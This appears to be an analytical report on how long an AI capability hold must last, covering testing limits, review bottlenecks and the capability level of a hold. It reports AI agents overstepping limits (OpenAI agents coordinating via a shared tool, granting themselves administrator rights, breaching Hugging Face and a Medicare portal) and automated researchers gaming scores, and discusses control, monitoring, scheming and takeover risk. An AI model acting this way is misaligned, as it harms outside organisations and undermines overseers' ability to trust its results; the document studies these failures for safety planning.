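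Different programmers, each working alone, wrote those 27 versions. Copies of one AI model have far more in common, so a developer who sets copies to watch one another should not multiply their error rates as if their mistakes were independent. A quick experiment can't establish how often they fail together either. Butler and Finelli show that if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

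### Failures that take time to appear

Running 100,000 copies for ten hours each gives a million hours of testing, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only after a copy has run for 1,000 hours. The 3/n rule does not apply here because it assumes that a copy is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its thousandth. When the failure rate changes with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each age of the system, which takes even more testing.

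A fault that appears only after a thousand hours of continuous use takes 42 days to find. Three rounds of repair and retest then take 125 days, whether testers have one copy or a million. Including the run that first exposed the fault, the total is 167 days, which is most of a six-month hold. Testing ten different repairs at once makes it more likely that one round will be enough, but even if it is, finding the fault and confirming the repair takes 83 days.

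Whether those 1,000 hours can be shortened depends on why the fault takes so long to appear. An agent on a long task usually runs out of room for its history, so it writes a summary and works from that. A summary may omit an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", and the agent then no longer has it. If each summary has a 99% chance of keeping the instruction, the instruction has a 90% chance of surviving ten summaries and a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. This loss depends on how many steps the agent has taken, not on elapsed time, so an agent that only generates text, and does so 14 times faster than usual, would get through its 1,000 hours in three days.

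Testers can also save an agent's state at hour 990 of a 1,000-hour run and replay the last ten hours thousands of times. This works as long as the repair leaves the first 990 hours unchanged. If the repair changes the model itself, the agent would probably have behaved differently from the start and reached a different state by hour 990.

Other failures build up among many agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents turned a shared software tool into a message board before they attacked Hugging Face in July. An internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May. In a separate test on 19 July, a model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator rights. Testing one agent in a fresh environment would not have revealed either problem.

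Each trial of a group effect needs a whole group, so 100,000 copies in groups of 1,000 allow only 100 trials. If none shows a failure, the upper bound on the chance that a group goes wrong is still 3%.

In one training run, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use didn't work, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. A test that finds no such behaviour early in a run like this is weak evidence about how the final model will behave.

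It is hard to tell how much of this needed calendar time. The research groups METR and Redwood Research analysed how the agents worked together, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. That period excludes the weeks in which the message board came into use. If the build-up depended on the number of messages, a larger or faster group might have gone through it in days.

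Adversaries cause another kind of delay. The 3/n rule treats tasks as random draws, but an attacker searches for the one input in a million that makes a model fail and then uses it every time. Once the developer blocks that attack, the attacker looks for another, and the developer learns how good a defence is only by waiting to see what people try. Teams of AI agents can play the attacker and shorten the wait, as OpenAI's did before the company restarted training in October. But human criminals may think of attacks that the agents miss.

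### How long the failures of 2026 went unnoticed

A trial with no recorded failure is evidence of safety only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers not to conclude from zero recorded events that a treatment is harmless, and to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If monitors catch a fraction d of all failures, then n trials without an alarm bound the true failure rate at 3/(nd). If they catch one failure in ten, bounding the rate at one in a million takes 30 million trials.

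In 2026 AI developers often noticed failures late.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Outside systems breached during evaluations (Anthropic) | From April | Some time before 30 July | 30 July |

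The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, got into the portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency responsible 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

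The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public 97 days after it happened. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI had classed Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity nine days before it emailed the agency. Under a hold, capability would not have advanced while evidence about an earlier system was still coming in.

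More AI labour could have saved some of those 97 days. Agents can read logs in parallel, so most of the eight weeks before 12 August probably passed because nobody had set them to look. People in two organisations spent the other six weeks on decisions, messages and checks, and more agents would not have made the email arrive sooner.

OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face intrusion much faster, in about eight days, but it had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

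Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, when it asked for help revoking stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that roughly ten days passed between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July and promised a technical report, which it published on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. By then OpenAI had brought in outside advisers, as well as METR and Redwood.

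Less is public about Anthropic's incidents. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's incidents to April and the company's disclosure to 30 July, at least three months later.

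None of these failures is known to have required any single agent to run for a long time. They happened during evaluations and internal work, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models in the July intrusion were running under reduced safeguards. The failures are evidence about how long a fault can go unnoticed, a delay that adds to the length of every test. If a fault takes 42 days to appear and another eight weeks pass before anyone notices it, one round lasts 98 days, and a six-month hold has time for only one full round.

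That delay is also the easiest to reduce. OpenAI now promises to alert staff within 30 minutes when monitors detect a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. Early signs can help even with failures that build up slowly. The message board was visible about six weeks before the attack, so testers who understood it would not have needed to wait for the attack.

### The comparison with biomedicine

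In biomedical research, living processes set the pace. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use what amounts to Amdahl's law, written in units of time:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of thinking, writing and analysis and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes that nothing can speed up. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project takes 19.5 months. If it speeds up the thinking 100 times and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times, the project takes 3.6 months, and the biology's share of the total rises from 8% to 83%. Making everything else infinitely fast would save only another 0.6 months.

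The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published reports, many of them about single tasks under favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge these factors against projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high, and seven said the same about the factor for coming up with hypotheses. One pointed out that their project had to measure an effect three months after treatment. People also add fixed delays, such as the 50 to 138 days that ethics approval takes on average.

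Adding patients to a trial helps find rare side effects but doesn't make slow ones appear sooner. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol. In 1971, researchers in Boston linked it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who were then in their teens or early twenties. Even a trial with a million mothers could not have shown this in its first ten years.

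AI developers can copy a model exactly, save its state, rerun it from any point and speed up its clock, none of which medical researchers can do with a patient. But developers don't know how long a fault that nobody has seen yet will take to appear, whereas a biologist planning an experiment usually knows how long cells take to grow. Testers who run every copy for 1,000 hours would miss a fault that first appears at 1,500 hours.

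## Human review of AI research results

After an experiment or a long test finishes, somebody has to decide whether to believe the result. If the next project builds on that result, it has to wait for the decision, so the time the decision takes is on the critical path, just as a training run is.

Suppose an alignment project consists of twenty results, each building on the one before. AI agents need one working day to produce a result, and a person needs five to check it. The project takes 20 × (1 + 5) = 120 working days, or about five and a half months. If the agents worked instantly, the project would still take 100 days. Halving the review time instead would cut it to 70 days.

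Twenty results take much less time when they don't depend on one another. The agents can produce them all on the first day, and after that the pace depends on the number of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Twenty dependent results | Twenty independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 working days | 101 working days |
| 5 | 120 working days | 21 working days |
| 20 | 120 working days | 6 working days |

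Extra reviewers can shorten the dependent chain only if they can split a single review. Five people who each check a fifth of a result might finish in a day, and the chain would then take 40 days. Splitting works for checking code or data, but less well for an argument that one person has to follow from beginning to end.

### Going ahead before the verdict

Agents could also keep working without waiting for review. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. The agents would then produce the 20 results in 20 days, and the last review would end on day 25.

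If a review finds a fault five days after the agents finished a result, the agents have to redo that result and the work that followed, which takes six days. The table gives average durations, assuming that reviewers catch every fault.

| Chance that a result is faulty | Waiting for each review | Going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 working days | 25 working days |
| 10% | 133 working days | 38 working days |
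| 30% | 171 working days | 76 working days |
| 50% | 240 working days | 145 working days |

Going ahead before review is finished is always quicker on these assumptions, but it wastes computing power, and it's a bad idea when acting on a faulty result could do harm before reviewers find the fault. It also needs five reviewers working at the same time, each able to judge one link without having understood the earlier ones. If one person has to understand the whole chain in order, the project again takes at least 100 days.

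### Results that are easy or hard to check

The five-day figure is invented, and the real one depends heavily on the kind of result. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

Carlsmith calls the easiest kind of research to review "number go up". It has a clear score, such as how often a model lies on a fixed test, which a computer can calculate in minutes. Most experimental alignment research is closer to what he calls normal science, where reviewers have to judge whether the experiment was a good one, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. These questions are vaguer, but further experiments can help answer them, and Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work in physics and biology.

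Conceptual research is the hardest to check, because neither an experiment nor a formal proof can settle it. People have to judge it by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy. In alignment, this research includes describing threats that nobody can yet test for, clarifying what it means for a system to have goals, and writing an overall argument that a system is safe enough to use. Experts often disagree about such work for years, so a planner can't estimate how many days the review will take.

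Carlsmith notes that conceptual work has the advantage that people can respond to it without waiting for a slow real-world experiment to finish. Some of it also becomes testable later. For example, researchers once discussed deceptive AI mostly in theory, and they can now run experiments on it. Turning an argument into an experiment may be the most useful way for a team to shorten a review.

How much the difficulty of human review matters depends on what the hold is for. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher, as good as the top human experts, mainly through a great deal of experimental work. But he assumes that a safe superintelligence would need conceptual advances that nobody can test right away. A hold that aims only to build the automated researcher would therefore involve fewer of the reviews that are hardest to finish.

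### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents have already done well on alignment problems with a clear score. Anthropic announced one such result on 14 April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as supervisor, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

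Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards (0.5 and 4 billion parameters), and each training run took less than two hours, so the agents had time for many rounds of experiments.

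The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another of the agents' methods failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily be noise. The team suspected that it had drawn out the model's knowledge poorly, not that the method had reached a fundamental limit.

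The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues patched the loopholes they found, but the agents found others. A clear score makes a result quick to check only if somebody has made sure the score is hard to fake.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covers a wider set of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents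 could not copy answers from a stronger model.

Three to five tests measured each failure. For each test, the score was

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the test results by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if even one test shows no improvement. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents and ran Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

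For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the Petri audits, the methods did better in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas in total for seven of the failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20%.

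The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if people and agents were equally good and every attempt were an independent draw from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four (about the number of human ideas per failure) by roughly 1.6 standard deviations on average. This weakens the claim that agents have better ideas, but it matters less for a hold, where the aim is to find a method that works. An agent also costs about $4 an hour, against the $150 paid to each researcher.

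Another experiment was closer to what a hold would require. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one brought the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

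Chen and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The audit covered only the ten failures that the agents were trying to fix. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents can't work on failures that have no test, and some failures may appear only after days of continuous work, so the method could slow down on the problems that matter most. They also say that people at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have set a higher bar.

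### Where the human time went

Human review hardly delayed either Anthropic project, because people had done much of the checking beforehand, when they built and validated the tests. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, a team that has its tests ready before a hold begins can save weeks of the hold.

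The August agents produced 1,601 methods, too many to read afterwards. One person spending an hour on each would need 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues had each agent write a short paper before it saw any results, so that it could not invent a justification later. One Claude monitor then read the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. After the runs, a further AI check confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score. The count includes only cases the monitors caught, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to hide.

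### Open-ended questions

Agents have done much worse on research that has no score for them to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions from two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model has shifted. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

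Human reviewers rejected both of the AI agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had started from hypotheses much like those of the human authors. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak experiments, and wrote up negative results. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

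Two papers are a small sample. The graders also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and much of the material so that others can judge. They caution that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions of this kind.

Experts took days to grade the research, a similar scale to the six days the agents had to do it. Rejected papers add to the review time for each useful result. If a review takes three days and one paper in ten is worth building on, an expert spends 30 days reviewing for each useful result, and hardly anyone else knows the question well enough to do it. A hold that gave a few specialists a large number of plausible papers to review could slow them down.

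### Code review under a mandate to use AI

Software companies ran into the same problem earlier, and one of them has good records of it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

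The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the company's total grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
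| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Human review did not limit output, because the company let it shrink. AI-written changes waited longer for review than similar changes by the same author, but the share that the company merged stayed roughly flat. If reviewers had kept to their old workload and coverage, total output could have grown only about 1.5-fold, in line with the number of reviewers.

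Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick bug fix. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and are weak evidence of whether the code will be easy to maintain. They also regard the company, which put no limits on AI use, as an unusually favourable case.

Alignment teams under a deadline would feel the same pressure as software companies to approve work without careful review. A company can reverse a bad software change the next day, but a wrong conclusion about whether a training method removes deception may become the basis for a dozen later projects before anyone notices the error.

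### When human understanding sets the pace

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which its writers call a very rough draft, considers a developer that has stopped at AI systems capable enough for a handoff if people could trust them. It argues that moving to smarter systems would probably not speed up the research, because people would have to hold the AIs back until they understood the work well enough to be sure it was correct.

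No measurements support this judgement, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. A person who reads 240 words a minute for six hours each working day would read about 11 million words in a six-month hold. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol, at the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, could write that much in five and a half hours.

People don't need to read everything an agent writes. If an agent proves a theorem in a formal language, a program can check the proof and people only have to understand the statement. A good test can likewise save people from reading a thousand failed attempts. In April, Wen and colleagues were spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that are harder to verify, and they suggest also training agents to be understandable.

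Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe a gap between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Faster agents produce more work to check, and people who stop doing the research themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But agents also free people from routine work and leave complete records, which human colleagues rarely do. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how researchers spend their time and how many faults turn up in AI-generated work under different levels of oversight. Such records would let a planner replace the invented five days with a measured figure.

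### AI reviewers

One response is to have AI systems do the reviewing too. If an AI reviewer could cut the five-day check to one day, the twenty dependent results would take 40 days.

AI reviewers are already quite good at finding faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature family journals and found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI and a human. Adding an AI to a human panel therefore brings in a nearly independent view, but replacing the whole panel with AIs loses a good deal of variety.

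Overlap between reviewers' blind spots matters for a chain of results. Suppose a chain has twenty results, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault, and a reviewer misses one fault in ten. The chance that at least one fault gets through is 18%. A second reviewer whose misses are independent of the first's reduces it to 2%, but a second copy of the first reviewer, with exactly the same blind spots, leaves it at 18% no matter how quickly it works.

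Somebody has to decide which of the faults a reviewer finds are fatal. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for comments. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Since both of the agents' papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

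Alignment research also has a circularity problem. People want the research because they don't know how far to trust their AI systems. If they accept its conclusions because an AI reviewer approved them, they are assuming that the reviewer is trustworthy and competent. Carlsmith raises a version of this problem. If building the first trustworthy automated researcher takes a lot of conceptual help from AI, that help has to come from systems that nobody yet has good reason to trust.

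Human review can fail even when the reviewer is not malicious. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, focuses on honest mistakes that both people and agents overlook, rather than on sabotage or the failure to find a solution. In that case, the research looks convincing and the developer becomes confident that the next model is safe when it is not.

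Carlsmith proposes that automated researchers start with the experimental work that is easiest for people to evaluate, including large numbers of experiments on AI reviewers themselves. People could hide known errors in research papers and see how many a reviewer finds, or stage debates between AIs on questions whose answers the testers already know. They could also look inside the models for signs of deception. Reviewers that pass would then move on to work that people find harder to judge. This reduces the circularity of using AI to review AI research but doesn't quite remove it, because people would still be trusting that a reviewer that does well on questions they can check will also do well on questions they can't.

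The testing itself takes time. If a team spent 30 working days on it and each review then took one day, the twenty results would be finished in 70 days instead of 120. With fewer than eight dependent results, the testing would take more time than it saved. A developer could avoid this delay by testing its reviewers before the hold began, but anyone relying on them would still have to decide how far to trust their verdicts on kinds of error that the tests did not include.

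## The level at which capability is held

A stronger model finishes its share of alignment research sooner, so a hold at a higher level of capability can be shorter. A stronger model is also riskier to rely on, because its work is harder to check and it could do more damage if it turned against people. Planners therefore have to choose a hold's level and length together.

One option is to hold capability now, at the level of existing models. Another is to let it rise until AI systems could take over alignment research, and hold it there.

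### The least capability that would allow a handoff

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, would start the hold only when models have just enough general ability for a handoff, a level it calls Min-H. The handoff is the point at which people let AI systems run alignment research and the decisions around it, including the design of the next generation of AI.

Min-H is a level of ability, so a model that reaches it may still be misaligned. With more work on drawing out its abilities and some narrow improvements, such a model could automate AI research and continuing safety research. The developer spends the hold making the model trustworthy and improving it at the kinds of safety work where it is weak, then hands the research over to it.

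Greenblatt and Larsen consider a responsible company with a lead of 1–12 months over its rivals. Until AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive, the company mostly prepares. After that it keeps raising capability while it builds safeguards and gets what safety work it can from its models. The hold at Min-H uses most of the lead but leaves some for the AI systems to use after the handoff. A longer hold lowers the risk of a bad handoff but raises the risk that a rival overtakes the company. Greenblatt and Larsen think a takeover by misaligned AI is still arguably the most likely outcome, because such a company has so little time.

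They would wait until Min-H mainly because a later hold gets more safety work out of each day and lets researchers study models closer to the dangerous ones. They see little gain in going further, since they expect human understanding to limit the research by then. Their argument also depends on an unstated assumption that reaching Min-H is fairly safe compared with going beyond it.

Nobody knows how capable a Min-H model would be. Larsen's 80% range for how much it would speed up AI research labour is 5 to 100 times. If safety research sped up by the same factor, work that takes ten years at human pace would take between about five weeks and two years.

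The roadmap has exceptions in both directions. Several depend on control, which means monitoring and restricting models that may be misaligned in order to get useful work out of them. Others depend on scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while working against its developers.

| Circumstance | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| Control would fail before Min-H | Perhaps hold earlier, although Greenblatt and Larsen would usually accept some early risk to have more time for the handoff |
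| The company has a large lead | Hold earlier, and again at Min-H |
| Chinese developers advance mainly through stolen models and methods | Slow down to their pace, which costs almost nothing |
| The models' ability limits the research more than human understanding does | Go higher, if control still works |
| A method reliably prevents scheming above Min-H | Go higher |
| The company wants a way out other than a handoff, such as computer emulations of human brains | Go higher, possibly to the limit of control |
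| The safety team can't stop a reckless company | Wait for stronger models before finishing the basic research |

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny say they would hand off to a model only slightly above the minimum capability needed. Smarter models are more likely to scheme and harder to supervise, and people would have less chance of recovering from a mistake. The usual argument for a stronger model is speed, which they mostly dismiss using Amdahl's law. A stronger model might work 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times, but it would not shorten the months, at least a few, that people would already have spent making the handoff safe.

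The strength of this argument depends on how much work is left for the models. If people need three months and the models then do work that would take humans a year, the stronger model saves about 17 days. If the models' work would take humans ten years, it saves nearly six months. In the ten-year case, Greenblatt and Stastny also argue that the first AI systems can decide for themselves, after the handoff, whether to pass the work to a stronger one.

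The minimum level may itself be very high, because a handoff might require models that learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a model could train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it would soon be well above human level in many fields. Redwood Research tentatively guesses that a handoff doesn't need this ability. If that guess is wrong, no moderate level of capability would be enough for a handoff.

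With more time, a developer need not rely on the models' good behaviour at all. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China raise a shared capability ceiling step by step, then stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. Billions of copies of the models study alignment in sealed and monitored data centres. The scenario was written by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him adds that the hold could go on indefinitely if alignment stayed unsolved.

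### Management against length

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thinks good management matters much more than the length of a hold. If a government imposed a hold late in AI development, he would rather have one year led by Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, than three years led by the average leader of an AI company.

Kwa expects AI systems to do most of the research. Once developers devote more than half their resources to safety and AI can speed the work up more than tenfold, he thinks the limits on progress are how strong a model people trust and how well they understand its findings. A good manager would use the strongest models that are still safe, watch them closely, and use each safety advance to run a slightly stronger model. The manager would also have to stop anyone from stealing the advances. Kwa guesses that good management could make research more than ten times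 faster than bad management, whereas he thinks a hold ten times longer would take immense political effort.

He illustrates the choice of level with three successive models. The last column is calculated from his figures, for work that would take ten years at human pace.

| Model | Speed-up of research | Existential risk per year of use | Risk from the model over the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
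| Agent-2 | 10 times | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Agent-3 | 20 times | 1% | 0.5% |
| Agent-4 | 40 times | 5% | 1.25% |

Each step up in capability doubles the speed and multiplies the yearly risk by five. If the models were the only danger, a manager would do best to choose the slowest one. Kwa concludes that it is very valuable to add speed without adding risk, for example by training a model on data specific to alignment work.

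Several people disagreed with Kwa. One expects everyone to die soon after any hold of fixed length that starts when AI can "help" with alignment. On that view a hold only adds years of life, so three years are worth three times as much as one, whoever is in charge. Kwa's position depends on a reasonable chance that alignment research succeeds during the hold.

Another critic expected AI to become dangerous before it doubled the speed of the research that matters. Kwa replied that models were improving faster at coding and mathematics than they were getting worse in behaviour or better at covert sabotage. He saw no scaling law by which misalignment predictably worsens with capability. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face, which counts somewhat against him, since they caused real damage while their effect on alignment research was still hard to measure. But his figures describe the risk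 of existential catastrophe, and the attack was far from that.

Kwa also listed ways he could be wrong. The most important is that people may still have to do safety research themselves after AI has automated capability research, because safety results are hard to verify. Most of his tenfold gains would then disappear.

### What a serial floor does to the choice

Kwa's figures treat all the work as something a faster model can shorten. But training runs, slow failures and human review set a minimum length for a hold, and a simple formula shows how much this matters. Of the formula and its inputs, only speed and model risk come from Kwa, and the numbers are illustrative.

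total risk ≈ (F + W/s) × (r + h)

F is the floor in years, W is the work that AI can speed up, in years at human pace, and s is the speed-up. The first bracket is the length of the hold. In the second bracket, r is the yearly risk from the model and h is the yearly risk from outside the project, such as a rival building something dangerous. In the table, W is 10 years and h is 5% a year.

| Model | No floor | Three-month floor | One-year floor | Three-year floor |
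|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 (10 times) | 5.2% | 6.5% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent-3 (20 times) | 3.0% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| Agent-4 (40 times) | 2.5% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |

Without a floor the fastest model is best, because it ends the hold in three months and leaves little time for anything outside to go wrong. With a one-year floor the middle model is best. Agent-4 then shortens the hold from 18 months to 15 compared with Agent-3, but adds four percentage points of risk for every year of it. On these numbers Agent-4 is the right choice only if the floor is shorter than about six and a half weeks, and Agent-2 is best once the floor passes two years and nine months. (Adding up yearly risks overstates the larger totals a little, but the order stays the same.)

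The outside risk matters just as much. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses 0.1% a year for existential risks that don't come from AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. An outside risk of 5% therefore assumes that rivals are racing ahead. If every developer had verifiably stopped and h fell to 0.1%, the totals without a floor would be 0.3%, 0.55% and 1.3%, and the slowest model would be best with any floor. So a company holding alone with rivals close behind has a reason to use stronger models, while a well-enforced international hold can use weaker ones. Carlsmith warns that the background risk may also rise during a hold, for example if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

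The formula also counts the model's risk during waits for a training run or a review, when a developer could shut the strongest model down. If the developer did so, the totals with a one-year floor would be 10.2%, 8.0% and 7.5%, and Agent-4 would be best again. Shutdowns would help less in practice, because waiting and work overlap, people would want to use the idle copies, and a thief can still steal a model that isn't running. Still, the calculation suggests that a manager should ration the use of a strong model during a hold.

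A floor also limits Kwa's claim about management. Suppose a good manager gets Agent-3's twentyfold speed-up and an average one gets a tenth of that, or twofold. Without a floor, the good manager finishes ten years' work in six months, while the average one does only six years' worth in a three-year hold. If the floor adds six months or less, the good manager still finishes within a one-year hold. If it adds a year, the good manager needs 18 months and no longer finishes within that hold, and three years is still too short for the average one.

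### Whether a late hold is harder to get

The calculation assumes that planners can hold at whichever level they choose. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, doubts this. AI at human level would be so profitable that companies and their lobbyists would fight a hold much harder. It would also speed up capability research, probably more than safety research, because AI tends to do best on tasks with measurable results. If someone in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would have much more trouble catching secret projects.

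Dickens also thinks commercial pressure would distort the decision of a developer at the last safe level, which has to weigh a sure loss if it stops against a possible catastrophe if it continues. His last reason is that AI able to replace human labour would change society so much that plans made beforehand might no longer make sense.

He concedes that AI is already unpopular and would become more unpopular if it took people's jobs. That anger might create enough political will to outweigh the money. Carlsmith also thinks that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

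People who want to wait have reasons besides the extra help they would get from stronger models. According to *AI pause the case for ASAP*, which disputes them all, some think the world has a limited amount of "pausing credit" and should save it for when it matters. Others fear a backlash if a hold comes early and no danger appears, or say that models aren't dangerous yet. The argument that models aren't dangerous yet has weakened since July. In Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, an imaginary company scales up aggressively until AI speeds up AI software research more than threefold, and only then chooses among several courses, including a long coordinated pause. If Dickens is right, the pause will be much harder to get by then.

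In 2026, developers stopped only some of their work and only for weeks, which fits part of his case. But these pauses were by individual companies, so they don't show whether governments could agree on a hold more easily now than at human-level capability.
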